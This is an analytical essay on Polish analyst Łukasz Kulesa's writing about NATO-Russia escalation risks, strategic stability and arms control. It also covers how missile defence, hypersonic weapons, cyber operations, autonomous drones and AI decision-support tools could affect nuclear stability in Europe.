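# Łukasz Kulesa on emerging technologies, AI and nuclear stability between NATO and Russia

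## Who Łukasz Kulesa is and what he means by strategic stability

Łukasz Kulesa is a Polish analyst of nuclear deterrence and arms control. Between 2014 and 2020 he wrote or co-wrote policy papers on how a crisis between Russia and NATO could become a war that neither side wanted. In the later papers he also examines how newer military technologies, from cyber tools to artificial intelligence, affect the agreements that governments made to prevent such a war. The central idea in this work is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for a decisive advantage in arms.

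He has alternated between government and think tanks. From 2010 to 2012 he was deputy director of the Strategic Analyses Department at Poland's National Security Bureau, which provides analysis to the Polish president's office. He also headed the arms control project at the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). European Sources Online's *Archive* of his publications lists a study of Poland and missile defence from early 2014. In 2014 he became research director of the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London organisation that works through former and rising political, military and diplomatic leaders. He left in 2019 and returned to PISM. According to the ELN's profile page, *Łukasz Kulesa*, he then directed the nuclear policy group at the Royal United Services Institute in London until December 2025, and is now back at PISM as deputy head of research.

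Kulesa, a former official of Poland's security bureau, wants NATO to deter Russia, but he has also spent much of his time considering how NATO's own moves look to the Russians. A reviewer for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, remarked of his 2016 ELN report that he tried to take a balanced view of Russian policy, unlike many of his European colleagues.

### The confrontation after 2014

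Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and in April NATO suspended practical cooperation with Moscow. Encounters between the two sides' forces became more frequent and more dangerous. *Dangerous Brinkmanship* (Frear, Kulesa and Kearns 2014) lists almost 40 incidents from the eight months after the annexation, including narrowly avoided mid-air collisions and simulated attack runs. Both sides then rearmed with each other in mind. *Trump, Putin and the Growing Risk of Military Escalation* (Kulesa and Shetty 2017) describes how Russia brought back full divisions in its western military district and held large unannounced exercises near its borders. NATO sent multinational battalions to Poland and the three Baltic states and set up a brigade-size "spearhead" force for rapid reinforcement. Kulesa and Shetty note that Russia's rearmament began in 2008, well before NATO reinforced its eastern flank,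 and that Moscow was at first preparing for local conflicts.

NATO and Russia blame each other for the deterioration in their relations. Kubiak (2019) sets out both accounts in *Towards a More Stable NATO-Russia Relationship*. NATO's grievances include Crimea, the war in eastern Ukraine, the use of a nerve agent on allied territory and the breach of a missile treaty. Russia's include NATO's eastward enlargement, allied military infrastructure close to Russian territory, and an American missile defence system that Russian officials believe could weaken their nuclear deterrent. The two sides also had few occasions to talk. The NATO-Russia Council, which they had created in 2002 for consultation, met ten times between 2014 and 2018, and from January 2018 Russia had no ambassador to NATO.

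### The texts and the evidence behind them

Most of the argument comes from six texts written before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The earliest, *NATO’s Evolving Modern Deterrence Posture* (Kulesa and Frear, 2017), dates from May 2017 and summarises a closed meeting that the ELN held in Brussels that March with NATO officials, diplomats, military leaders and scholars. Every participant came from a NATO country. Kulesa's brief with Shatabhisha Shetty, the ELN's deputy director, followed in June. It is based on published sources, and its classification of the ways a conflict can escalate comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

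The European Leadership Network (ELN) published two reports in 2018, while Kulesa directed its research. *Envisioning a Russia-NATO Conflict* (2018), published in February, covers how a war might begin, unfold and end. It draws on a workshop that the ELN ran with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. This was evidently the December 2017 workshop described in *Envisioning a Russia-NATO Crisis and Conflict* (2017), a notice from the Estonian think tank ICDS. Ben Hodges, then commander of the US Army in Europe, was among the speakers. The experts on Russian strategy who took part were based outside Russia. *Russia and NATO* (2018), published in April, covers how the two sides' deterrence postures affect each other.

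The February 2019 report was a joint project with the Russian International Affairs Council. Katarzyna Kubiak edited it and Kulesa sat on the editorial team, so its proposals are not his alone. The team held workshops in Moscow and Brussels with 13 senior experts from NATO countries and 17 from Russia, interviewed officials on both sides, and tested its ideas on some of them before publishing. The last text, *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control and Its Impact on European Security* (Kulesa 2020), is his own work. It is based on published literature, and he wrote it for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European think tanks. It is his fullest statement on technology, but it came out in January 2020, after he had left the ELN, so its views should not be attributed to the ELN.

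So at least three of the six grew out of closed meetings. Such meetings are good evidence of what experienced people worry about, and those worries matter in themselves because a government acts on what it thinks its rival is about to do. A retired general can explain how a headquarters would read an unannounced exercise, which no public database records. But the organisers choose the guests, and readers of a summary without names can't tell whether a point came from one person or the whole group. A workshop also can't measure how probable a war is. When Kulesa and Shetty suggest that the risk may be greater than in the later decades of the Cold War, they are giving a considered opinion, without an estimate that anyone could check.

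The Brussels participants, who came from NATO countries, thought that the Kremlin might mistake an early NATO decision to send reinforcements for preparation to attack, and might escalate in response. This is plausible, but they were guessing how Russians would think. The 2019 project is stronger on this point because its Russian participants included Valentin Korabelnikov, who ran Russian military intelligence from 1997 to 2009. Even so, most of the military men and diplomats on both sides had retired, and their expectations do not prove what their successors would do.

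### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading a possible attacker that it would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Kulesa and Frear write that it therefore happens "in the mind of the adversary", which makes success very hard to prove. If Russia does not attack Estonia, NATO's battalion there may have dissuaded it, or Russia may never have meant to attack. Nor can anyone easily show that this year's posture (the forces, deployments, exercises, plans and statements a state or alliance uses to deter) works better than last year's. The adversary also has to be able to understand the signals it is sent. Stating exactly what would trigger a response encourages an opponent to act just below that threshold, but the opponent may not believe a vague threat. Kulesa and Frear complained that NATO neither knew nor tried to measure what effect its behaviour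 was having.

A military posture can deter an attack and still be dangerous. The April 2018 report from the European Leadership Network mainly criticises Russia and NATO for each designing a posture to prevent war without enough thought about how the two would interact, which made their relationship needlessly prone to crises. Whether a military measure discourages an attack is therefore a separate question from whether it is stabilising, meaning that it gives neither side a new reason to shoot early or to build more weapons.

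The concept of strategic stability comes from the fear of surprise attack. Brustlein (2018), in *The Erosion of Strategic Stability and the Future of Arms Control*, traces it to the 1950s. Before nuclear weapons, a country hit by a surprise attack could often give up ground, recover and fight on. Nuclear weapons removed that hope, and ballistic missiles then cut the warning time. Leaders who believed an attack was coming had a strong reason to strike first, even if they had never wanted a war.

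Kulesa bases his version of strategic stability on a definition of arms control, from which he derives two kinds of stability. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve certain purposes: making war less likely, limiting its scope and violence if it comes, and lowering the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Arms control in this sense aims to make continuing hostility less dangerous, and it does not require friendship or even disarmament.

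- **Crisis stability** exists when neither side, in the middle of a crisis, sees a gain in launching a surprise strike or in escalating to nuclear use.
- **Arms race stability** exists when neither side expects the other to achieve a breakthrough in the number or quality of its weapons, which would force it to respond. Predictability, openness and restraint in building strategic forces all help.

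Roughly, crisis stability serves the aim of making war less likely and part of the aim of limiting it, while arms race stability mostly holds down the cost of being prepared. Brustlein defines the terms a little differently. He separates "first-strike stability", which depends only on the technical characteristics of each side's strategic forces, from crisis stability, which also depends on emotion, misperception and miscalculation. He ties arms race stability to the fear that the opponent would gain a real advantage by using nuclear weapons first. Kulesa's wording is looser because it covers any breakthrough in armaments. This makes it easier to include missile defence or precise conventional missiles, but harder to say when arms race stability has failed, because almost any new weapon can look like a breakthrough to a worried planner.

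Improving one kind of stability can worsen the other. Suppose a country keeps 100 nuclear missiles in silos. Satellites show where the silos are, so a rival might hope to destroy the entire force by aiming two warheads at each. In a crisis, the rival is tempted to fire first, and the owner is tempted to launch before the missiles are lost. If the owner instead puts the missiles on trucks and scatters them through a forest, crisis stability improves, because the rival no longer knows where to aim and the owner can wait. But the rival cannot count the trucks either. If its planners cannot rule out 200 missiles, they will plan for 200 and ask for more of their own, which worries the owner in turn and makes arms race stability worse. Inspections can help, because inspectors can count the trucks at their base without learning where they will go later.

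### The two treaties

Two agreements between Washington and Moscow put these ideas into practice in the years Kulesa was writing about. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. A ballistic missile of that range, fired from within Europe, leaves its target only minutes to react, so eliminating these missiles mainly helped crisis stability.

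New START, which the two presidents signed in Prague in 2010, limited the longer-range forces. Each country could have up to 700 deployed delivery systems (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 1,550 warheads on them. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real total could be higher than the official one. Data exchanges and on-site inspections let each side see what the other had and, within limits, what it would have the following year, as arms race stability requires. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019 and New START in February 2026.

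Kulesa thinks people may have overrated the part arms control played in ending the Cold War, since it served mainly to fit each arsenal to its mission. He also points out that negotiators concentrated on weapons that could reach American or Soviet soil and left the shorter-range, "tactical" nuclear weapons in Europe without limits, although these were the most likely to devastate the continent. Yet he calls the contribution of arms control to preventing nuclear war "incontestable", which is too strong, because it is no easier to show that a treaty prevented a war than to show that a battalion in Estonia did. There is a better case that the treaties improved predictability, since each government learned from inspections what it would otherwise have had to guess. Even that predictability had a gap, because New START put no additional limits on new kinds of strategic offensive weapons and only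 allowed either side to raise their appearance in consultations.

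## How a NATO–Russia crisis could become a war nobody planned

Most of Kulesa's writing on escalation is about governments misreading the reasons for each other's military moves, such as putting a brigade on alert. Inspections under the missile treaties let each government count the other's weapons, but they did not help it work out why the other had made such a move.

### Four kinds of clash

In their June 2017 brief, Kulesa and Shetty sort possible clashes by what the people involved intended. In an accidental clash, nobody intended even the first event. Their example is a fighter pilot who manoeuvres close to the other side's surveillance aircraft in international airspace and hits it through a mistake or a mechanical fault. They doubt that the side whose crew died would simply accept an apology. But they think a collision is unlikely to lead straight to war unless a government was already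 looking for a pretext.

In an inadvertent clash, one side takes the first step deliberately but does not foresee how the other will interpret it. Russia might raise the readiness of its air defences around the Baltic, or either side might hold a large exercise with an unfamiliar feature, and the other might mistake this for the start of an attack. Constant propaganda and sabre-rattling add to the danger, because either side can miss a real warning among the empty ones.

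Kulesa and Shetty rate the probability of an intentional clash, one that a government decides to start, as low. They think neither side is likely to try to conquer large territories or overthrow the other's government, since the attempt could end in nuclear war. They find it easier to imagine a limited operation in which Russia seizes something small, stops, takes up defensive positions, and leaves NATO to accept the loss or start a bigger war. A NATO country could also use limited force as a warning, as they suggest Turkey did when it shot down a Russian aircraft in 2015.

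In the remaining type, "mixed", a government enters a crisis with no plan to use force but decides to use it later, when everything else seems to have failed. The crisis may begin outside the military field, with sabotage or a cyber operation, and lead to combat. Or two powers may back opposite sides in somebody else's war and move from political promises to sending weapons, then trainers, then troops. Kulesa and Shetty saw this happening in Syria and point out that local forces may hope to drag a major power into the fighting.

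These types overlap. A collision can kill a crew by accident, but it leads to war only if someone decides to retaliate, which makes it a mixed case. The typology therefore works better for the first event in a crisis than for what follows. It also depends on knowing what the other side intended, which a commander watching an unidentified drone cross the border does not know.

### The argument about decision time

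Kulesa and his co-authors worry most about the inadvertent kind, largely because there might be so little time to correct a mistake. The argument is spread over two briefs of 2017, the one with Shetty and the earlier one by Kulesa and Frear. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Russian military doctrine stresses speed, surprise and the early use of overwhelming force.
2. NATO needs a long time to bring reinforcements to its eastern border.
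3. NATO must therefore decide very early in a crisis whether to mobilise, or let its military commanders decide.
4. Moscow may read an early mobilisation as preparation for an attack.
5. Each side then has a reason to move first.

The second premise reflects how thin NATO's eastern defences were in 2017. Kulesa and Frear compare the battalions in Poland and the Baltic states to a tripwire and the spearhead force to a detonator, with neither yet connected to a bomb. A serious defence depended on reinforcements, which NATO's governments would have to agree to send while Russia did its best to divide the allies. One way to save time is to take the decision away from the governments. In *Meeting the Russian Conventional Challenge*, Kramer and Binnendijk (2018) called for giving NATO's Secretary General and top commander authority over force movements before a conflict. The drawback is that troops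 could be on the move before elected leaders had tried to negotiate an end to the crisis.

In its April 2018 report, the European Leadership Network explained how the two deterrence postures make this worse. Russia's "integrated strategic deterrence" calls for pre-emptive action in all fields to dominate the early stages of a conflict, and for keeping the opponent off balance with aggressive statements and moves. Under its "modern deterrence", NATO wavered between wanting to show restraint and fearing it would look weak, so it unintentionally sent confusing signals. Brustlein also thought that Russia's deliberate ambiguity and secrecy about its operations could drive escalation in Europe.

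### An alert in the Baltic

Suppose NATO is holding a large exercise in Poland and Lithuania at a tense moment, and Russia puts its long-range air-defence batteries in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between those two countries, on higher alert. Crews drive launchers out of their bases and switch on more radars. Kulesa and Shetty's example stops at the possible misreading, but their premises suggest how events could continue.

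The Russian general staff may have ordered the alert only to protect its bases while so many NATO aircraft are nearby. But it would also order one before invading Lithuania, to keep out the transport planes bringing NATO reinforcements. NATO's intelligence officers can see the launchers and radars, but they cannot tell from them why Russia ordered the alert.

If NATO waits and an invasion follows, its troops will have to arrive through airspace that Russian missiles already cover. If it sends them at once and the alert was only a precaution, it will have moved an army towards Russia for nothing. If NATO's leaders judge the first mistake to be nine times as bad as the second, they should send the troops as soon as they put the chance of an invasion above one in ten, even though nine out of ten alarms at those odds would be false.

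The Russian general staff then has to interpret the reinforcements. Because it knows its own alert was defensive, it may struggle to see why NATO would need more forces except to attack. It also knows that NATO would probably begin any air campaign by destroying those same batteries. If Russian officers fear losing them as much as NATO fears arriving late, a small suspicion may be enough for them to act too, perhaps by jamming NATO's radars or moving missiles within range of the airfields where the reinforcements are landing. NATO then has better evidence that Russia plans to invade than it had at the start, though neither side has done anything it considers aggressive.

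### How well the premises hold

Sending troops is a much smaller step than opening fire, and the last premise holds only if the side that fires first gains a great deal. Russia might gain that much, because troops are easiest to hit at ports and airfields, before they disperse. The premise is weaker for NATO, because 32 governments would have to agree to attack a nuclear power on suspicion. The European Leadership Network took this into account in its February 2018 report, and expected that individual allies would probably act in a conflict before NATO reached consensus.

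Charap and Haukkala (2026), in *Europe's Next War*, describe such a case, in which Russia begins an unannounced exercise near the Baltic states. One of them fears that Western Europeans and Americans will argue for too long, so it strikes the Russian forces before they can cross the border. The incentive is real, but a small country would be starting a war it could survive only with help from the allies it hadn't waited for. Mobilising on its own seems more plausible, and might alarm Moscow almost as much.

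Analysts disagreed about whether Russia would strike first. According to CNAS's *Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack* (2018), an influential group of Russian military thinkers wanted a doctrine that allowed long-range conventional strikes, or limited nuclear ones, once a NATO attack seemed imminent. The Kremlin had apparently refused so far and kept the idea out of its public doctrine. This seems at odds with the European Leadership Network, which in the same month described a Russian posture built around pre-emptive action. The two accounts may both be right, since war plans need not match published doctrine, but nobody outside the Russian general staff can check.

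The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens the first premise. Russia used exercises to mass its forces on the border in late 2021 but did not attack until late February, and by the spring its troops had retreated from Kyiv. A doctrine of speed and surprise evidently does not guarantee either. But a small operation would need much less preparation, and the argument depends only on NATO's planners fearing a fast attack.

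NATO's lead times may have shortened as well. Finland joined the alliance in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, and Charap and Haukkala report that NATO has been planning several new multinational formations in the region. With more troops already there, NATO would need to rush in fewer during a crisis. But Russia is likely to add troops too. Finnish military intelligence expects it to increase its forces along NATO's northern border from 30,000 to 80,000 after the war in Ukraine ends.

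### How likely, and how hard to stop

The February 2018 report concluded that a war between Russia and NATO was unlikely and avoidable. If one did break out, it would most likely start inadvertently, especially after a "hybrid" campaign of sabotage and covert pressure, which is easy to misjudge. Once fighting had begun, neither side would have much chance of controlling it or ending it as planned, though Russia had perhaps thought about the problem more.

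Six weeks later, by contrast, the Carnegie Endowment's *Preventing Escalation in the Baltics* (2018) called the risk of deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation "dangerously high". This may be closer than it sounds to the earlier judgement that the overall risk was low, since even a small chance of nuclear war is dangerous. Neither judgement includes a number that would settle the matter.

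The evidence better supports pessimism about controlling escalation. Participants in the meeting that Kulesa and Frear summarised doubted that Russia sees escalation as planners often do, as a series of gradual steps with chances to stop and negotiate. They expected that Russia might threaten to use nuclear weapons early on. NATO had trouble explaining what its nuclear forces would do if Russia overran the forward battalions before reinforcements had set out, and Moscow might conclude that NATO would do nothing. Neither side had given much thought to how they would de-escalate. Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage Western support for Kyiv, which fits the prediction about early threats.

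### Misreading or aggression

Despite the decision-time argument, Kulesa and Frear think NATO should be willing to take some steps that might alarm Moscow. "Escalation is not a dirty word", they write, and NATO should relearn how to use it as a tool of deterrence and not let ill-founded worries about provoking Russia stop it from defending itself. They also warn in the same brief that Russia might misread early reinforcement. They try to reconcile the two positions by proposing that NATO keep few troops on the border and rehearse large reinforcements regularly and openly, so that a real one would look familiar. This helps with the risk of misreading, but less so in a crisis, when Russia would have to tell another rehearsal from the start of a war.

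Mattelaer (2026), in *Making Russia Fear Escalation Again*, thinks the main danger is Russian confidence. Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons than NATO has in Europe. In Mattelaer's view, the Kremlin believes that it could answer a conventional defeat with limited nuclear strikes and that Western governments would then give way. It therefore does not fear a conventional war and feels free to do almost anything short of an open armed attack, such as cutting undersea cables, plotting assassinations or flying drones over air bases. If that is right, better defences will not stop the campaign, because Russia can cause trouble far more easily than NATO can guard everything, and NATO has to convince Moscow that it too is willing to escalate. Mattelaer points out that NATO, in its 1967 strategy, named the threat of escalation as the main deterrent to anything less than a full nuclear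 attack.

The weak point in Mattelaer's argument is the evidence that the Kremlin is confident. Mattelaer infers this from Russian behaviour, but concedes that Russian decision-making is opaque. The same behaviour would also make sense for a government afraid of NATO, since a state sure of winning a war has less need of saboteurs it can disown. Mattelaer partly accepts this by crediting NATO with making Russia wary of a conventional war.

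Charap and Haukkala draw the opposite lesson from the same campaign. They consider a premeditated Russian attack "a remote prospect" as long as NATO stays fairly united, because Moscow expects to lose a conventional war against the alliance. They fear what happens if NATO loses patience. In one of their scenarios, a cable is damaged and NATO seizes a Russian tanker. Moscow answers with destructive cyberattacks, both sides call up reservists and move forces to the border, and the United States sends long-range missiles to Europe. Russia then strikes the missiles first, because its strategists believe Washington would use them early in a war to hit Russia's leadership. Mattelaer's list of responses includes a tougher line on the "shadow fleet", the tankers that Russia uses to evade sanctions. That might involve seizing a tanker, which Charap and Haukkala fear could be the first step to war.

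Long chains of events are less likely than they seem. If each of the five steps after the damaged cable had a 50 percent chance of happening, about 3 percent of such provocations would end in war. Fortune (2026) reports four Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and 18 in 2025, including some by drones that were probably Russian but not confirmed to be. At those odds, 18 provocations would have made the chance of war in 2025 over 40 percent, so at least one of the steps must be much less likely than 50 percent. The first is the obvious candidate, because NATO has seldom retaliated. That could change, since Charap and Haukkala quote Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, as saying in November 2025 that the alliance was considering "being more aggressive".

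### The record since 2022

Accidents have so far turned out roughly as Kulesa and Shetty expected. In November 2022 a missile fell in eastern Poland and killed two people. It turned out to be a Ukrainian air-defence missile, launched against a Russian bombardment. According to Riddle's *We Don’t Need War*, NATO stressed at the time that it saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Because Russia had not fired the missile, we cannot tell from this episode whether a NATO country would accept an apology from Moscow. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that one of the many incidents around the Baltic could lead to open conflict if it caused casualties.

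On 10 September 2025 a group of Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down. Observers disagreed about whether Russia had sent them deliberately. The European Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Hold the line* (2025) that the scale, duration and path of the flights suggested a deliberate provocation. Kavanagh (2025), in *Poland’s drone scare is not grounds for Nato escalation*, described the drones as having strayed. An analyst quoted by the Kyiv Independent thought the Russians had sent them on purpose but had taken care to limit the danger, since the drones carried no explosives and avoided big cities. Nobody outside Russia could say whether the incursion was, in the terms of the 2017 brief, accidental or intentional.

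The incident did not lead to war. Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the mutual defence clause. The fighters had destroyed Russian military equipment without killing any Russians, which probably made it easier for Moscow to let the matter drop. The Deep Cuts Commission's *A Three Body Problem* warns that the risk of escalation grows when governments lump together routine military flights, deliberate signals and stray drones.

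In *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, Allison describes how Western governments gradually lifted their restrictions on arms deliveries between 2022 and 2025 despite Russian threats, and attributes the avoidance of the worst outcomes to a mixture of threats and restraint. This counts against the idea that Moscow treats every hostile step as the start of an attack. But governments took these steps over months and years, with time to watch Russia's reaction to each. The decision-time argument is about days or hours, and nothing since 2022 has really tested it. The February 2018 conclusion that a direct war would be almost impossible to control is also untested, because NATO and Russia have not fought one.

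The war in Ukraine has also shown that a state can attack deliberately because it has badly misjudged its opponent. Baunov (2025) argues in *By Sending Drones Into NATO States, Russia Is Repeating the Mistakes of 2022* that the Kremlin counted on Ukraine to be weak and is now counting on NATO to be weak and divided. Charap, who thinks an attack on NATO is improbable, told 80,000 Hours that Russia stays out of a war with NATO because it expects to lose, and that it invaded Ukraine because it expected to win easily. On both accounts, peace depends on how Moscow judges its opponent's strength, which it got badly wrong in 2022.

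Moscow would be most tempted to make such a mistake on a small scale. The Belfer Center at Harvard has studied a possible limited Russian incursion around the Estonian city of Narva, and considers it much more likely than a full-scale offensive to cut off the Baltic states. Kulesa and Shetty would call such an incursion intentional. But if Moscow expected NATO to give in and NATO fought, neither side would have planned the larger war that followed. The usual distinction between inadvertent war and Russian aggression leaves out this case.

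Governments now take the possibility seriously. In August 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe travelled to Moscow and reportedly warned Russian officials against attacking their European neighbours. A commentary on the visit in UnHerd (2026) accepted that the danger was growing but attributed it to retaliation and insecurity on both sides, and recommended reassurance over military pressure.

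## How new weapons, cyber operations and AI affect nuclear stability

In his January 2020 paper, Kulesa gives three reasons for the crisis in arms control. The political reason is that governments had valued arms control less and less since the mid-1990s and, as their disputes multiplied, put deterrence ahead of restraint. Russia's attack on Ukraine and its treaty violations made this worse. The structural reason is that Washington and Moscow kept a two-country model from the 1960s and 1970s that had no obvious place for China or for new kinds of weapon. The third reason, which Kulesa calls "perhaps the most crucial", is the advance of technology and of new ways of waging war.

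Soviet and American officials adjusted their negotiations when single missiles began to carry several warheads, each with its own target, and again when some intermediate-range weapons proved able to reach Soviet or American soil. Building on his chapter in the Latvian volume *Riga Dialogue Afterthoughts 2019*, Kulesa complains that nobody made a similar adjustment for precise long-range conventional missiles, missile defence, cyber weapons, new nuclear designs or weapons in space. He is criticising diplomats as much as technology. A weapon that no treaty covers isn't necessarily harmful, so each one needs a separate argument about how it could make nuclear war more likely, and Kulesa mostly leaves those arguments to others.

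### Missile defence and precision strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Precise conventional missiles threaten that ability because they might destroy silos, bomber bases or command posts without the attacker using nuclear weapons. Missile defence threatens it by shooting down whatever is launched in reply, and the threat is greater when an attacker has both.

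Suppose a country has 400 nuclear warheads, and its rival has a defence that can engage 50 incoming warheads and stop 80 percent of them. Against a full attack, the defence stops 40 and lets 360 through, so it makes little difference. But if the rival first destroys 90 percent of the warheads on the ground, only 40 are left for retaliation. The defence can engage all of these, and only eight get through. Even a small defence therefore gives the first country a reason to launch early in a crisis and to build more warheads in peacetime.

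Kulesa says arms control has failed to address the growing importance of precision strike and missile defence. He adds that if the treaties lapsed, other countries might see one side's progress in missile defence as destabilising and respond with nuclear measures. He does not claim that any existing defence could stop a Russian strike.

The 90 percent is the doubtful number in the example, because missile submarines are very hard to find, as *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, points out. If 200 of the 400 warheads were at sea, an attacker could destroy all the others and still face 200, of which 160 would get through. The former CIA director Stansfield Turner said in 1983 that he did not believe any Soviet leader could be confident enough to try such an attack. But governments keep their missiles for decades,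 so they have to guess what a rival's sensors will be able to find over that time.

### Hypersonic weapons

The hypersonic weapon that worries planners most is the glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and glides through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Long-range ballistic missiles already fly at more than twenty times the speed of sound, but a glide vehicle flies much lower, so the curve of the earth hides it from radar for longer. A ground radar can see an object 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but one 40 kilometres up from only about 700. At ten times the speed of sound, a glider covers those 700 kilometres in about four minutes.

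The other problem with a glider is that its path does not reveal its target. A defender can work out roughly where a ballistic missile will land from its arc, but a glider heading for an airfield might still turn towards a command bunker. Ellison and colleagues fear that a government that thinks it could lose its leaders and communications within minutes will plan to launch its missiles on warning, or to strike first.

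Satellites reduce the problem because they can detect the rocket's heat at launch. Ellison and colleagues cite researchers who think existing satellites could also track gliders through most of their flight, and sceptics who doubt this would work in practice against several at once. The loss of warning time may therefore be smaller than the radar figures suggest, although the target would remain uncertain. This loss matters less in Europe, where ordinary ballistic missiles already leave only minutes to react. Kulesa mentions hypersonic technology among the developments that made the arms control crisis partly predictable, but he does not explain how it would affect a military crisis.

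### Cyber operations and entanglement

Cyber operations can endanger nuclear stability by interfering with the systems that control nuclear weapons, or by starting a dispute that escalates into armed conflict. Kulesa addresses the first danger in his 2020 paper, where he writes that offensive cyber tools raise questions about whether nuclear forces, early warning and command systems are vulnerable. The joint report that Kubiak edited in 2019 covers both dangers, as well as the risk of attacks by third parties and of governments blaming the wrong culprit, by mistake or for political reasons. For example, if a criminal group shut down a Russian military network and Moscow blamed Washington, Russia might retaliate against the United States.

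Breaking into nuclear systems is difficult because the most sensitive ones have no connection to outside networks. An attacker often needs an insider and may spend years without success. Ellison and colleagues describe an American campaign against North Korea's missile programme that seems to have included sabotaged components and possibly electronic interference, and in 2016 the missiles began failing in flight. They still expect cyber operations to remain a supplement to physical attack.

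An attacker might, however, break into a nuclear system while pursuing a conventional aim, because nuclear and conventional forces can share sensors, communications, bases or missiles. This sharing is called entanglement. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, gives two examples. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks and can trigger missile defences, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Kulesa says governments have not dealt adequately with the risk that entanglement will turn a conventional or cyber conflict into a nuclear one, and refers readers to the work of James Acton at the Carnegie Endowment.

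Suppose NATO and Russia are fighting a conventional war in the Baltic, and Russia is firing conventionally armed Iskander missiles at NATO airfields. American satellites detect each launch and alert the airfields' missile defences. Russian hackers break into the ground station that processes the satellite data, hoping to blind those defences for an hour. The hackers have no nuclear purpose, but the same station would also warn Washington of a nuclear attack on the United States.

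American technicians find the hackers' code. It may only copy data, or it may be able to shut the station down or feed it false signals, and the technicians could need days to find out. If they disconnect the station to clean it, the United States loses part of its warning during a war, but if they leave it running, nobody can trust what it shows. Either way, the president has a reason to put bombers and submarines on alert. Russian officers, who know that the hackers were targeting only the airfields, then see American nuclear forces preparing for something.

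How alarmed Washington should be depends partly on what the satellites do besides nuclear warning. Suppose American officials put the chance of an imminent Russian nuclear attack at 1 in 1,000. They assume that Russia would certainly break into the station before such an attack, and that there is a 1 in 10 chance it would do so in a purely conventional war. Finding the code should then raise their estimate to about 1 in 100. If the satellites served only for nuclear warning, Russia would have little reason to touch them in a conventional war. If the chance of a break-in during such a war were 1 in 1,000, the same discovery would raise the estimate to about 1 in 2. Entanglement makes each intrusion less alarming, but in this example it also makes an intrusion a hundred times more likely in a conventional war.

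Ellison and colleagues see little reason to regard disruption of early warning as "anything other than a sign of an impending first strike". That is too strong for satellites that also help to fight a conventional war, since an enemy might attack them for that reason alone. A 1 in 100 chance that a first strike was coming would not justify launching missiles, but it could well justify an alert, which Moscow would then have to interpret.

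### Autonomous weapons

A drone that can search for targets without constant instructions can stay out longer and keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. This makes it useful for finding missile launchers that move to avoid attack. Some nuclear weapons may also become autonomous. SIPRI cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once deployed. Kulesa notes only that arms control has yet to cover fully autonomous or AI-enabled weapons.

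The war in Ukraine has partly tested how a nuclear power reacts to such attacks. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 includes drones among the air attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, but this is only weak reassurance for NATO. Kyiv had an obvious reason to attack the bombers, because Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up. Moscow would have much more to fear from NATO drones over the same bases.

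### What Kulesa says about AI, and what others add

Kulesa says very little about AI. He mentions it four times in the 2020 paper, when discussing the causes of the arms control crisis and possible futures. He writes that governments would be exploring its strategic uses whatever happened to arms control, that arms control has not absorbed it, that a new agenda would have to include it, and that limits on it may be impossible to verify. He never explains how AI could start a crisis or make one worse. He does not appear to have published a study on it since, and the European Leadership Network's profile of him does not list AI among his research interests. The network took up the subject after he had left, publishing *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, in which Saltini (2025) thinks that cautious use could improve intelligence gathering but also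 sees significant risks.

SIPRI looks at AI outside the nuclear forces, especially software that advises commanders, while public debate often concerns whether a machine might launch nuclear weapons by itself. If such advisory software helps both sides detect and respond to threats faster, leaders may feel they have to decide faster too, which would leave even less time for decisions in a NATO–Russia crisis. The danger is greatest for Russia and the United States, which keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning.

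The advice may also be hard to question. A minister can ask a human analyst why she expects an attack, but many machine-learning systems don't show the reasons for their answers. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias, and they have even less chance to check it when time is short. SIPRI adds that AI is better at calculating where a missile will land than at inferring what a government intends. This limitation would matter if an air-defence battery went on alert in Kaliningrad, because commanders across the border would need to know why.

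AI might also find hidden mobile missiles and submarines by combining satellite images with other sensor data, which would make a first strike that destroyed most of an arsenal more plausible. SIPRI does not expect this to threaten large, varied arsenals soon, although smaller ones, such as Pakistan's or North Korea's, may become more vulnerable. Between Russia and the United States, bad advice from AI is therefore the more immediate worry.

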